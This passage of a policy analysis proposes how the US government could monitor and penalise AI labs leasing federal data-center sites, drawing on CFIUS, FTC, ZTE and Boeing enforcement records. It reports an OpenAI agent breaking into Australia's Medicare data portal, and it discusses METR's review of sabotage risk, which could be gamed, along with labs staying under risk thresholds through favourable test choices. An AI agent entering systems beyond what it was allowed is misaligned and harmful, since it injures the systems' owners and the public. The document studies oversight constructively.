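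The access also let METR correct Anthropic's public account. In August, the company published a risk report saying AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the company might plausibly have passed it. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A lease with a threshold needs someone who can judge whether it has been crossed, which nobody could have done here from the public report alone.

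In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report by Anthropic, its host, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

The public saw much less of the evidence behind the November assessment than METR did. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The remaining evidence depends heavily on one index of benchmark scores, which shows progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices of method gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. A skeptical reader of the published evidence could doubt there was much speedup. METR was more confident because of evidence it could not publish, but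 it conceded that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and the right to say whether its findings depended on them. A lease should include both rights. METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic has good reason to keep the redacted material from rivals, since helping them go faster could itself be dangerous. That reason does not justify withholding the evidence from an official with a duty of confidentiality. The lease could entitle the Energy Department and CAISI to the full report and let the lab redact only the public version. Mowshowitz, who praises Anthropic for allowing the study, wants Congress to subpoena the rest, but a contract would get the same evidence to the government without one.

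Anthropic has since widened the access. In October, it announced that METR staff would work much as employees do. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six of them have desks and equipment in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic and other companies also signed a White House accord promising to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

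But all of this depends on the company's consent, and a lab with something to hide would not have invited METR in. METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models might sabotage work, and acknowledged in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

Monitoring also takes a lot of staff time. METR spent about 27 person-weeks on one question at a cooperative company. A Defense Department officer with 27 agreements has less than two weeks a year for each.

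### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable."

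If OpenAI knew in June, it withheld the information, and a short deadline with a real penalty might have made it disclose the breach sooner. If it found out only in September, its own monitoring had missed the breach, and a deadline that starts when the company becomes aware would not have helped. A government that relies on self-reporting can't tell which happened without seeing the company's records.

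CFIUS has had the same trouble. It said it fined T-Mobile $60 million in 2024 partly because the company failed to report incidents promptly.

An inspector at a data center would have seen nothing wrong in June, because the computers were running normally and the agent did its damage over the internet. Someone with access to the agents' activity records might have noticed, so a monitor should check a sample of outside connections every month, especially failed logins and connections to government systems.

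The lease should also require the lab to notify the owner of any system its model enters at the same time as it notifies the Energy Department. A duty to report only to the department would have left Australia waiting for American officials to pass the message on.

### CAISI's staff and powers

CAISI is the obvious body to test a lab's models under a lease, but it lacks the powers of a CFIUS monitoring agency. It cannot order a lab to hand over a model, and it has no right to enter a data center or read a company's records. It signed its first voluntary testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. When the Commerce Department renamed the organization in 2025, the department described CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. That role may make CAISI hesitate to find its partners in breach.

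A contract could give CAISI the powers it lacks. The lab would grant CAISI specific rights in the lease, and the Energy Department would act on CAISI's findings. CAISI could then stay on good terms with the labs, because the department, as landlord, would impose any penalties.

Staffing is a harder problem. When Congress first funded the institute, in fiscal 2024, it allowed up to $10 million. At $300,000 a person, including overheads, that would pay for about 33 specialists and nothing else. Assigning three testers to each of five labs would take nearly half of them, and CAISI also writes standards and evaluates foreign models. The national laboratories could lend experts on nuclear and biological weapons, and the department will need their help anyway because some testing in those areas involves secret information.

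### Verification built into chips

If chips could reliably report what they had done, a monitor would need to trust the lab less. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that could prove how much computing a training run used, how many other chips they worked with and where they were, without the lab having to reveal its code or data. Some could also refuse to run without a license.

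A trustworthy total of the computation used in each training run would be most useful on a federal site, where the government already knows the location and can count the chips. It would close the gap in the operator's records that could allow a training run to go undetected.

Leases cannot yet rely on monitoring built into chips. O'Gara and colleagues list open problems, including how to stop a well-funded attacker from tampering with the chips, protect trade secrets, and make one system work across different chip designs and networks. New chip features also take a long time to reach production.

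Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a small "guarantee processor" to each AI chip, which could produce verifiable claims about what the chip had done or would do. To trust those claims, governments would have to oversee the factories, keep a register of chips and data centers, and take finished devices apart to look for tampering. If inspectors tested one device in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, but only a 1% chance if there were ten. Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a model might take only one compromised device. Random testing would therefore work much better against a large hidden training program than against theft.

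An American lease would need less technical monitoring than a treaty between rivals, because inspectors can enter the building. The lab could agree to turn on compute reporting once CAISI has approved a version that the lab's chips support. Until then, the department should rely on the operator's records and on people inside the lab.

### A minimum monitoring plan

The plan below covers a first group of five labs, each using one federal site. It assumes that the leases contain the duties on security, testing and incident reporting, and that the site's developer and the lab sign separate agreements.

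| Checkers | People | Access | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department agreement officers | 2 | All reports, records and staff | Monthly meeting with each company; answers to proposed changes within 15 business days |
| Security engineers from the national laboratories | 3 | Buildings, servers, chip inventory, door and login records | Each site every three months in the first year, then twice a year; one visit a year without notice |
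| CAISI testers | 15 | Each covered model, including a version without its refusal safeguards | Before wide internal use, before release and every six months afterward |
| Resident monitors, two at each lab | 10 | Training plans, test results, usage records, agent activity and incident files | Continuous, with a written report every month |
| Outside auditor, from a different firm | As needed | The same records, to recheck a sample of the monitors' work | Once a year |

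Each officer would have five agreements, a third of the Defense Department's target, because data security agreements take more work and all of these would be in their first year, which is the busiest. The engineers would make 20 visits that year, half as many as CFIUS made in 2025 for all 234 of its agreements. If two engineers spend three weeks on each visit, including preparation and the report, the visits would take 120 weeks of work, which three engineers could just manage in a year.

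The 20 government employees would cost about $6 million a year. A lab with a 1-gigawatt site loses that much in about seven hours of delay, so the expense is small compared with the value of the help. Hiring the staff would be harder than paying them, since Treasury officials told GAO that security clearances slowed hiring at their department. The department should therefore advertise the jobs before it signs the first lease.

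Two resident monitors could not do what METR did on every subject at once. They should check the operator's computing records and the agents' outside connections every month, and spend the rest of their time on one larger question that the department would choose each quarter. Their reports would go to the department and the lab on the same day, so the lab could dispute findings but not edit them before the department saw them. The lab could not dismiss the monitors without the department's consent, and its employees could speak to them without a manager's permission. The yearly audit could also meet the audit requirement that Illinois will impose from 2028, if the state accepts it.

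Illness, budget cuts or a change of administration could leave some of these posts empty. A 2008 executive order directs the lead CFIUS agency to seek adequate resources for monitoring an agreement, and a lease should likewise include only duties the government has the staff to monitor. If the department can hire only the two officers and three engineers, it should include the security duties, which those five people can check, and leave out the testing duties until CAISI has the staff to use them.

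## How negotiated undertakings have been broken

Some companies break their agreements with the government even after they have appointed security officers and accepted inspections. CFIUS's website lists nine penalties it imposed between 2018 and 2024. Eight were for breaking an agreement, a written assurance or an order, and one was for lying in a filing. The fines total about $91 million, of which T-Mobile accounts for $60 million, and the median is $1 million. Facebook, ZTE and Boeing broke undertakings to other parts of the US government, and those cases have a much fuller public record.

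### The first CFIUS fine

In 2016, a company that CFIUS has never named signed a mitigation agreement that required it to adopt security policies and report to the government. It repeatedly failed to set up the policies, and its reports were inadequate. CFIUS fined it $1 million in 2018. The committee disclosed the fine in a short notice on 12 April 2019, according to Kroll's *$1M Fine Crystalizes Importance of Well-Ordered CFIUS Compliance Program* (2019).

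Before this $1 million fine, CFIUS had preferred to change a company's behavior and have outsiders check compliance, as Davis Polk's *CFIUS Imposes $1 Million Civil Monetary Penalty for Breach of Mitigation Agreement* explains. CFIUS's notice, *Penalties Imposed Pursuant to Section 721(h)* (2019), cites the committee's power to reopen a deal after a serious breach but lists no penalty except the fine. CFIUS has not explained how it discovered the breach or whether the company improved. The monitoring agency was supposed to receive the reports, so it could hardly have missed that they were poor.

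The Treasury Department's *CFIUS Enforcement* reports two fines from the committee's creation in 1975 through 2022. One was a $750,000 fine in 2019 against a company that failed to restrict and monitor access to protected data. This violated an interim order, which protects sensitive assets while CFIUS reviews a deal.

### T-Mobile's late reports

T-Mobile, whose majority owner is the German company Deutsche Telekom, signed a national security agreement in 2018 to get clearance for its merger with Sprint. CFIUS found that between August 2020 and June 2021 T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorized access to certain sensitive data and failed to report some of the incidents promptly, which delayed the government's efforts to investigate and limit any harm.

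The company disputes much of this. It told Insurance Journal (2024) that technical problems during the merger had affected information from a small number of law enforcement requests, that the data never left the law enforcement community, and that it had reported the problem "in a timely manner." It also said that nobody had broken into its systems (TechRadar, *T-Mobile fined $60 million over unauthorized data access*). Outsiders cannot judge who is right, because the agreement is secret and CFIUS has not described the data or the harm.

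CFIUS sent T-Mobile a notice of penalty in 2023 and announced the $60 million fine on 14 August 2024, 38 months after the last incident. The fine was about 0.3% of the $23 billion that T-Mobile paid for Sprint. CFIUS says the company has since worked with it to improve compliance. Enforcement this slow would lag far behind changes at AI labs. At the recent pace of growth, the computing capacity of the largest data center would double more than five times in 38 months.

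In *CFIUS Is Locked and Loaded*, Cooley, Cunningham and Carone (2024), three lawyers at the firm Weil, doubt that the T-Mobile fine was proportionate to what look like ordinary problems of combining two large companies. They also warn that heavy penalties could discourage companies from telling the government about their difficulties. This objection is serious because the agencies learn of most violations from the companies. But CFIUS fined T-Mobile partly for reporting late, and its guidelines treat timely disclosure as a reason for leniency. Companies therefore have reason to report sooner, provided they believe that the government would otherwise find out.

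### Shareholders who removed the directors

In another case, a national security agreement required a company to have independent directors, including a security director, and a government security committee on its board. The majority shareholders had all the independent directors removed, which left the security director's post vacant and the committee unable to function. CFIUS fined the company $8.5 million in 2024.

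CFIUS has not published the date of the directors' removal or how it found out. The settlement also closed an investigation into whether the company had broken the agreement by transferring intellectual property to third parties. If the company did break it in this way, the directors' removal would have left nobody on the board responsible for objecting.

CFIUS usually requires independent directors only for the most serious national security risks, according to *CFIUS has circled its civil enforcement wagons* (Linney, Cook and Jansen, 2025). Cook works as a third-party monitor for companies under CFIUS agreements.

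The sample access clause for an Energy Department site requires the department's approval before a lab appoints a Security Officer, but not before it dismisses one. A lab could therefore remove an officer it found inconvenient and take ten business days to propose a successor. The clause should also require approval for dismissals and name a deputy who takes over immediately.

### Missed deadlines and misplaced assets

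CFIUS imposed three small fines in 2023. In two of the cases, a foreign buyer failed to sell its interest in an American business by the date it had agreed to. Both buyers had also broken other terms, made no serious effort to sell for a long time, and failed to give timely warning that they would miss the deadline. CFIUS fined one $200,000 and the other $100,000, taking into account the difficult market during the COVID pandemic and, in the smaller case, the company's size and inexperience.

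The third company had promised to keep a statement on its website disclosing its foreign ownership, so that customers could decide whether to trust it with their data and technology. It twice failed to keep the statement up. Managers were involved, the company did not report the violations, and it had no compliance procedures or training. It paid $990,000, almost five times the larger fine for missing a sale deadline. CFIUS weighs the circumstances of each violation, so the size of a fine does not reliably show how seriously it takes a type of duty.

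In 2024, CFIUS settled a case against several parties to an agreement over the purchase of assets from an American business. The parties were supposed to transfer certain sensitive assets to a protected subsidiary when the deal closed, but they failed to ensure this, which could have given the foreign buyer access to those assets. CFIUS fined the parties $18 million, part of which it could waive if they repaired the damage. The buyer also agreed to give up its interest in the subsidiary. This is the only one of the eight published breaches in which CFIUS reports that the settlement changed who owned the assets.

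A similar mistake could easily happen at an AI lab. If a lease required the lab to move its model weights into a secure enclave before starting work at a site, an engineer might leave a copy on the old servers. An inspector who checked only the new enclave would find no violation.

### Forged documents in a filing

The remaining 2024 penalty, $1.25 million, was for lying to CFIUS during a review. A foreign buyer's filing and later submissions contained five material misstatements, including forged documents and signatures. Some misstatements concerned where the money for the purchase came from. CFIUS discovered them in its own investigation and rejected the filing, and the parties abandoned the deal.

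No mitigation agreement existed, so the buyer had broken no negotiated promise. Counting this case with the other eight would exaggerate how often companies deceive CFIUS after signing an agreement. It is relevant to an earlier stage of AI bargains, when bidders describe their owners and security plans. The Energy Department should check those descriptions before it signs a lease that relies on them.

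### Facebook's privacy order

In 2011, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then sharing it. Facebook settled without paying a fine. The final order, issued in August 2012, barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy controls and required it to get users' consent before overriding their settings. Facebook also had to run a privacy program and have an outside assessor review it every two years for 20 years.

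According to the FTC, Facebook was breaking the order within months. Users could limit their posts to friends, but apps their friends installed could still collect the information. Facebook announced in 2014 that it would end this practice, but some companies kept access until 2018. The FTC also alleged that how strictly Facebook enforced its rules on app developers often depended on whether it benefited financially from them.

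The assessor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, reviewed the two years to February 2017 and concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. During that period, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The public did not learn how much data was involved until March 2018, when newspapers published the account of a man who had worked with the firm.

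The FTC announced a $5 billion settlement in July 2019, 16 months after the newspaper reports and more than six years after the first alleged violations. Facebook neither admitted nor denied the charges. The fine was far larger than any earlier privacy penalty but equaled only a little more than a month of the company's revenue. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it left Facebook's business model intact.

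The new order required a privacy committee of independent directors and regular personal certifications by the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The assessor could no longer rely mainly on what managers said and had to do its own sampling and testing. In May 2023, the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of breaking the new order as well. Meta rejected the accusation.

The 2012 order passed most of the five tests of an enforceable commitment. It named the company, provided for outside checks and fines, and did not let Facebook change it alone. But the outside checks missed the main problem for years, because the assessor reviewed a privacy program and nobody regularly tested what data an app could collect. An AI lease that required only an audit of the lab's security program could fail in the same way, so the inspector also needs to try to copy the model's weights.

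### ZTE's bonuses

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment, admitted in March 2017 that it had illegally sent American equipment to Iran and misled investigators. It agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion. The Commerce Department suspended $300 million of this, along with a seven-year ban on American companies supplying ZTE, on condition that ZTE kept to the settlement.

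ZTE had told the department that it would dismiss four senior employees involved in the scheme and discipline 35 others by cutting their bonuses or reprimanding them. It dismissed the four but paid nearly all the others their full bonuses. It gave the department false assurances about this in letters in November 2016 and July 2017. The department asked for proof in February 2018, and ZTE admitted the truth in March.

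The department activated the ban on 15 April 2018, about nine months after the second letter and six weeks after the admission. ZTE depended on American chips and software, and by 9 May it had stopped its main operations. President Trump then intervened on the company's behalf. In June, ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior managers, and accept, for ten years, a compliance team chosen by the department. The department lifted the ban in July.

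Keeping its promise would have cost ZTE a tiny fraction of what it lost by breaking it, so a low cost does not guarantee compliance. The Commerce Department acted much faster than CFIUS did against T-Mobile because it had agreed on the punishment with ZTE in advance and could use payroll records to check whether ZTE had cut the bonuses. An official supervising a lab could likewise ask for the record behind a routine claim, such as the access logs showing that a dismissed employee's account had been closed.

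### Boeing's compliance program

Two Boeing 737 Max planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021, Boeing signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a criminal charge and later drop it if the company keeps its promises. Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration about software involved in the crashes. According to Legal Dive, it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. It also promised to improve its program for preventing and detecting fraud. The Justice Department did not require an independent monitor, so Boeing reported on its own progress.

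On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 Max in flight. On 14 May, the Justice Department told the court in a letter that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to "design, implement, and enforce" the promised program. Boeing maintained that it had complied. The letter does not mention the Alaska Airlines flight (MPR News, *DOJ says Boeing broke deal that avoided prosecution*, 2024), so it is unclear whether prosecutors would have reached the same conclusion without the accident.

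In July 2024, Boeing agreed to plead guilty and accept an independent monitor for three years. The Justice Department (2024) attached its factual basis for the breach finding to the plea agreement. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the agreement that December, partly because of how the department planned to choose the monitor.

The Justice Department, by then under President Trump, changed course and made a non-prosecution agreement that would let Boeing avoid a conviction. The department's *United States v. Boeing Company* dates the agreement to 29 May 2025. The $1.1 billion package included fines, compensation for the families, and spending on safety and compliance. Boeing would hire an independent consultant in place of the monitor. The judge criticized the agreement but dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Avoids US Criminal Charge in 737 Max Jet Crash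 Case* (2025).

Families of the victims challenged the outcome and lost. In March 2026, the Fifth Circuit (2026) held that the department had not violated their rights. The families' lawyer complains in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now said it was too late. In May, the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

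Boeing paid more money but was never convicted, though a breach was supposed to lead to a conviction. Nearly 18 months passed between the breach finding and the dismissal of the case. Boeing's duty to build an adequate compliance program was also broad enough that people can disagree about whether a company has met it. A lab that promised to maintain "an effective safety program" could likewise argue for years about whether it had done so.

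### Sorting the breaches

The breaches fall into four types, though several cases involve more than one. The table puts each case under its main type and omits the forged filing, because there was no undertaking to break. The 2019 case involved an order that CFIUS may have imposed without negotiating.

| Type | Case | How it came to light | Time to sanction | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect | First CFIUS fine | Not published; the company's reports were inadequate | Within three years of the 2016 agreement | $1 million |
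| Neglect | Interim order on data access | Not published | Not published | $750,000 |
| Neglect | Two missed sale deadlines | The dates passed without a sale | Not published | $200,000 and $100,000 |
| Neglect | Missing website statement | The company did not report it | Not published | $990,000 |
| Neglect | Assets left outside the protected subsidiary | Not published | Not published | $18 million and loss of the buyer's interest |
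| Neglect | Boeing | Justice Department review | 12 months from the breach finding to the new agreement | $1.1 billion package, no conviction |
| Late reporting, with neglect | T-Mobile | Disputed; the company says it reported in time | 38 months after the last incident | $60 million |
| Dismantling the oversight body | Independent directors removed | Not published | Not published | $8.5 million |
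| Deception, with neglect | Facebook | Newspapers and a former insider | More than six years after the first alleged violations | $5 billion |
| Deception | ZTE | The government asked for proof | About nine months after the last false letter | Supply ban, then $1 billion and $400 million in escrow |

Neglect is the most common type, but it is also the easiest to prove because an investigator need not show intent. Some of the companies in those rows may have broken their promises deliberately. For example, the two that missed their sale deadlines had a financial reason to wait for a better price.

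No company in the table openly refused to perform. The closest recent example involves a presidential order rather than a negotiated agreement. In 2025, President Trump ordered Suirui International to sell Jupiter Systems, an American company it had bought in 2020. Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026) reports that Suirui did not comply and the Justice Department sued. Open refusal gives the government an obvious reason to go to court, whereas a company that complies slowly or partially can avoid a lawsuit for years.

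### How a lab under pressure would break its promises

A lab racing its rivals is most likely to break an agreement by neglecting its duties and then reporting the problem late. This can happen without anyone deciding to do it, because security and safety work competes with the next model for engineers and chips and can gradually lose them.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team that month. The promise was voluntary, and nobody outside the company could check how it used its chips.

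Google released an experimental version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but did not publish any safety documentation until about three weeks later. Critics, including members of the British Parliament, accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments, but Google maintained that it was meeting them. The delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach may be a more serious example of late reporting, if OpenAI knew about the breach in June.

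Suppose a lab has agreed that only 50 people may have access to its weights. Two weeks before a release, it finds a serious bug that would take another 20 engineers to fix. The lab should ask the Energy Department for consent, but the answer might take days. A manager gives the engineers access, intending to tell the department after the release. By then, the lab would have to admit both the extra access and the delay in reporting it, so it becomes more reluctant to report with each week that passes. A duty officer at the department who could approve temporary access within a few hours would remove most of the temptation.

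Deception becomes more likely when an honest answer would trigger an expensive duty. In the original Boeing fraud, the company wanted regulators to let pilots fly the 737 Max without expensive simulator training, because requiring it would have made the plane less attractive to airlines also considering its Airbus competitor. Two Boeing pilots hid information that might have led the regulator to require more training. A lab whose own test results decide whether it must halt has a similar incentive to deceive.

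A lab could sometimes stay below a threshold without lying, by choosing the more favorable of two test methods or by testing a model before it had finished training. METR disagreed with Anthropic over whether Anthropic's models might already have crossed a warning threshold, and nobody has shown that either side was dishonest. When a result is that close, a lab can stay below the threshold by interpreting it generously. Duties that depend on the lab's own judgment are therefore the most exposed to deception.

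Oversight is more likely to be dismantled in a crisis, when it could happen quickly. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and three of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal left the board. This broke no agreement with the government, but an approved director at a lab could face the same pressure from employees and investors, for example after reporting a dangerous model to the department.

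The evidence for this ranking is thin. It comes from about a dozen cases, only a few of which involve AI companies, and those companies' promises were voluntary. A contract with real penalties should reduce neglect, because managers would assign people to the work. It could also make deception more attractive, since honestly reporting a breach would expose the lab to those penalties.

### What the public record leaves out

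The law requires CFIUS to keep company filings confidential, including the fact that a company filed. CFIUS could name T-Mobile because the company had already disclosed its agreement. The agreements are also secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies CFIUS fined had unusually strict terms or were unusually careless.

Even the number of fines is uncertain. CFIUS reported four for 2023, according to Export Compliance Daily's *CFIUS Issued Record-Setting 4 Penalties Last Year, Opened Other Probes* (2024), and Kirkland & Ellis counts five for 2024. The website lists only three for 2023 and four for 2024. One of the two missing cases may be T-Mobile, counted in both years because CFIUS sent the notice in 2023 and settled in 2024. There is no public explanation for the other.

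The list can also be out of date. Linney and colleagues consulted it on 22 January 2025 and found six penalties for 2023 and 2024, but not the $18 million settlement, which CFIUS dates to 2024.

Many breaches never reach the list because CFIUS does not fine the company. It may instead send a letter stating that a violation occurred, usually for a first, inadvertent breach that did little or no harm. One company received such a letter for failing to keep protected information on a separate network, and another for failing to prevent unauthorized access to restricted intellectual property. CFIUS does not publish how many letters it sends. An AI lab's first security failure might well result in a private letter too.

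CFIUS disclosed no fines for 2025, but Pillsbury cautions that it may still have imposed some. CFIUS also made half as many site visits as in 2024, so it could have found fewer breaches. Kirkland & Ellis thinks lapses in government funding explain the drop in visits better than a change of policy does. If so, the lack of disclosed fines might reflect a shortage of inspectors rather than better behavior by companies.

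The breaches that come to light are probably not typical. Outsiders can see a missed sale date or a missing website statement, but they may not see a copied file. At the 2025 rate, an agreement gets a visit about every six years, so inspectors have about a one-in-six chance of finding a breach that lasts a year and that only a visit would reveal. Four discovered breaches of that kind would suggest about 24 in total. This calculation cannot give a total for CFIUS, because nobody knows how many breaches are of that kind.

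An AI program could do better by having two teams look for breaches separately. Suppose that over a year the resident monitors at the five labs find 12 breaches, and an outside auditor, checking the same records without seeing the monitors' findings, finds ten. Six breaches appear on both lists, so the auditor found half of the monitors' 12. This suggests that it finds about half of all breaches, and that the total is probably about 20. The two teams found 16 between them, so both missed about four.

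Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking some and counting how many of those turn up in a later catch. For audits, it works only if the auditor checks the full records, or a random sample of them, without help from the monitors. It also underestimates breaches that a lab deliberately hides, because both teams are likely to miss those. The Energy Department could publish the yearly totals by type, without naming the labs, and the public would know more about compliance at five AI labs than it knows about CFIUS's 234 agreements.

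## Penalties that still work once the data center is running

A monitor's finding changes a lab's conduct only if the government responds with a penalty that is worse for the lab than complying. CFIUS has a written procedure for penalizing violations, and much of it would work in a lease.

### From a finding to a fine

When a monitoring agency concludes that a company has broken an agreement, it may close the matter with a letter of noncompliance. The letter imposes no immediate penalty, but CFIUS can count it against the company after a later violation. One company received only a letter after it transferred assets to a foreign-controlled business in violation of a CFIUS order.

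All of CFIUS has to approve any fine the agency wants. The committee then sends the company a notice describing the conduct and the amount of the fine. The company has 20 business days to petition for reconsideration and offer a defense, and the committee has another 20 to make a final decision. The two sides can extend these periods or settle at any time before the decision. The T-Mobile case took much longer than those 40 business days.

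CFIUS decides how severely to penalize a company by weighing factors it published in 2022. The Treasury Department lists six groups of factors. One concerns accountability and future compliance, one concerns harm to national security, and the rest are mostly about the company's behavior. CFIUS asks how senior the people who knew about the violation were, how long they knew before CFIUS did, and how soon the violation occurred after the agreement began. It also asks whether the security officer had enough authority, access and independence. Reporting the violation, cooperating, repairing the damage quickly and investigating the cause all count in the company's favor.

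The guidelines attach no amounts to these factors, so a company cannot predict its fine. That lets CFIUS treat unusual cases fairly. A published scale of fines would be better for an AI lab deciding whether to report a breach, because the lab could see in advance how much it would save by reporting.

CFIUS can also negotiate a remediation plan, a list of fixes with deadlines. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Penalties and damages* (2022), CFIUS has grounds to find a material breach if the company fails to carry out the plan. It can make the company file its future foreign deals for review for up to five years, or ask a court for an injunction. The government can sue to collect an unpaid fine as a debt.

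As a last step, CFIUS can withdraw the safe harbor and review the original deal again, which could end with a presidential order to sell the business. The statute allows this only after a material breach for which CFIUS finds no other adequate remedy.

### The 2024 penalty formula

For breaches of an agreement, the old rules capped each fine at $250,000 or the value of the deal, whichever was greater. Treasury had not changed the $250,000 figure in over 15 years. Under the final rule in the Federal Register, the maximum for each violation of an agreement made on or after 26 December 2024 is the greatest of four amounts:

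- $5 million
- the value of the violator's interest in the American business at the time of the deal
- the value of that interest at the time of the violation
- the value of the deal

The third amount makes the most difference. Suppose a foreign company buys all of a small American software firm for $40 million, and the firm is worth $2 billion when the owner breaks the agreement. The old maximum was $40 million per violation, and the new one is $2 billion. An AI lease also needs a maximum that can rise after signing, because a sum that would hurt a lab when it signs could be trivial three years later.

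The rule also raised the maximum penalty for a false statement in a filing from $250,000 to $5 million. It extended this penalty to false answers that companies give while CFIUS is monitoring them, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes. One commenter objected to the increases, arguing that most breaches result from human error or misunderstanding. Treasury replied that a violation does not automatically lead to a fine.

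CFIUS has not published a fine under the new formula. A higher maximum may not lead to higher fines. The old rules already allowed a fine of up to $23 billion, the value of the Sprint deal, for each of T-Mobile's violations, but CFIUS settled for $60 million.

The Energy Department cannot copy these fines into a lease, because CFIUS's power to fine comes from a statute and no statute gives the department similar power over a tenant's AI models. Until Congress changes that, the department can collect money from a lab for breaking a promise only under the contract.

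### The Jupiter Systems suit

The government's most forceful recent attempt to enforce a CFIUS decision concerns Jupiter Systems, a California company whose processors run video walls for every branch of the American military. Suirui, a Chinese firm, bought Jupiter from Foxconn in 2020 without notifying CFIUS. In 2024, CFIUS asked the companies to file a notice, and concluded that no mitigation agreement could remove the risk. On 8 July 2025, President Trump ordered Suirui to sell Jupiter within 120 days.

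CFIUS extended the deadline twice at the companies' request, to 3 February 2026, according to the Justice Department. Suirui still had not sold. The Wire China's *Behind the Screens* (2026) quotes a December 2025 email in which Suirui told American officials that it promptly reported every meeting with them to the Chinese authorities.

The Justice Department sued on 9 February 2026, the first time it had gone to court to enforce a presidential order of this kind. It asked the court to appoint a receiver, an outsider who would run the company while the case continued. Suirui replied that it was willing to sell on reasonable terms, that nobody had shown any misuse of Jupiter's products in five years, and that CFIUS had withheld the unclassified evidence against it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026),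 the court let the companies raise a due process defense over the government's objection, but found that CFIUS had told them its concerns and given them a chance to answer.

On 26 May, the court appointed the receiver. It decided that monitoring, reporting or more time would not remove the risk, because each would leave Suirui in control. Suirui still owns the company but no longer runs it. Suirui appealed, and on 3 June the court refused to suspend the receivership during the appeal. Freshfields' *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (2026) calls the ruling a significant win for CFIUS and predicts that courts will defer to the committee on national security.

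But Jupiter was running out of money. In June, the receiver expected Jupiter's cash to last until mid-July. In August, The Wire China's *Jupiter Systems Part II* (2026) reported that the company had recently held less than $1 million in the bank, could find no rescue except an offer from Suirui, and was close to bankruptcy. If it fails, the military will lose a supplier it has relied on for more than two decades.

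The government therefore won the main early rulings but may still lose the military processor supply it was trying to protect, even if Suirui is mostly to blame. Freshfields thinks Suirui's failure to sell voluntarily probably worsened Jupiter's finances, and the court blamed most of the harm on Suirui's delays.

An AI data center lease could use the fairly simple procedure the court accepted, in which the government explains its concerns and hears the company's answer before it acts. The receivership is also a useful model because it took control away from the owner without closing the business. A data center with paying customers would have more income than Jupiter, though it would also owe large payments on its chips and buildings. But the court could appoint a receiver partly because the CFIUS statute lets the Attorney General seek "appropriate relief," including a forced sale. A lease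 would have to create a comparable right.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a lab has promised that testers will see each new model before its staff use it widely. Skipping that step would let the lab finish a model six days sooner. If the model will bring in $1 billion a month, breaking the promise is worth about $200 million to the lab.

If the lab cares only about money, it will keep its promise when the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection is larger than the gain from breaking it. With a one in four chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed $800 million to outweigh a $200 million gain. At the same odds, a fine of $60 million, the largest CFIUS has published, deters only breaches worth less than $15 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million deters only those worth less than $250,000, or about 11 minutes of the new model's income.

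Delay weakens a fine further. If a company's money earns 10% a year, paying a $60 million fine 38 months after the breach, as T-Mobile did, is equivalent to paying about $44 million at the time of the breach. That would deter only gains below $11 million.

The required penalty also depends on how likely the government is to impose it. If officials who discover a breach impose the full penalty only half the time, the lab has a one in eight chance of paying, and the required penalty doubles to $1.6 billion.

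Better monitoring reduces the required penalty. A one in two chance of detection would cut it to $400 million. Monitoring is usually the cheaper approach, because two resident monitors cost about $600,000 a year and a lab will resist a $400 million penalty much more than hosting an inspector.

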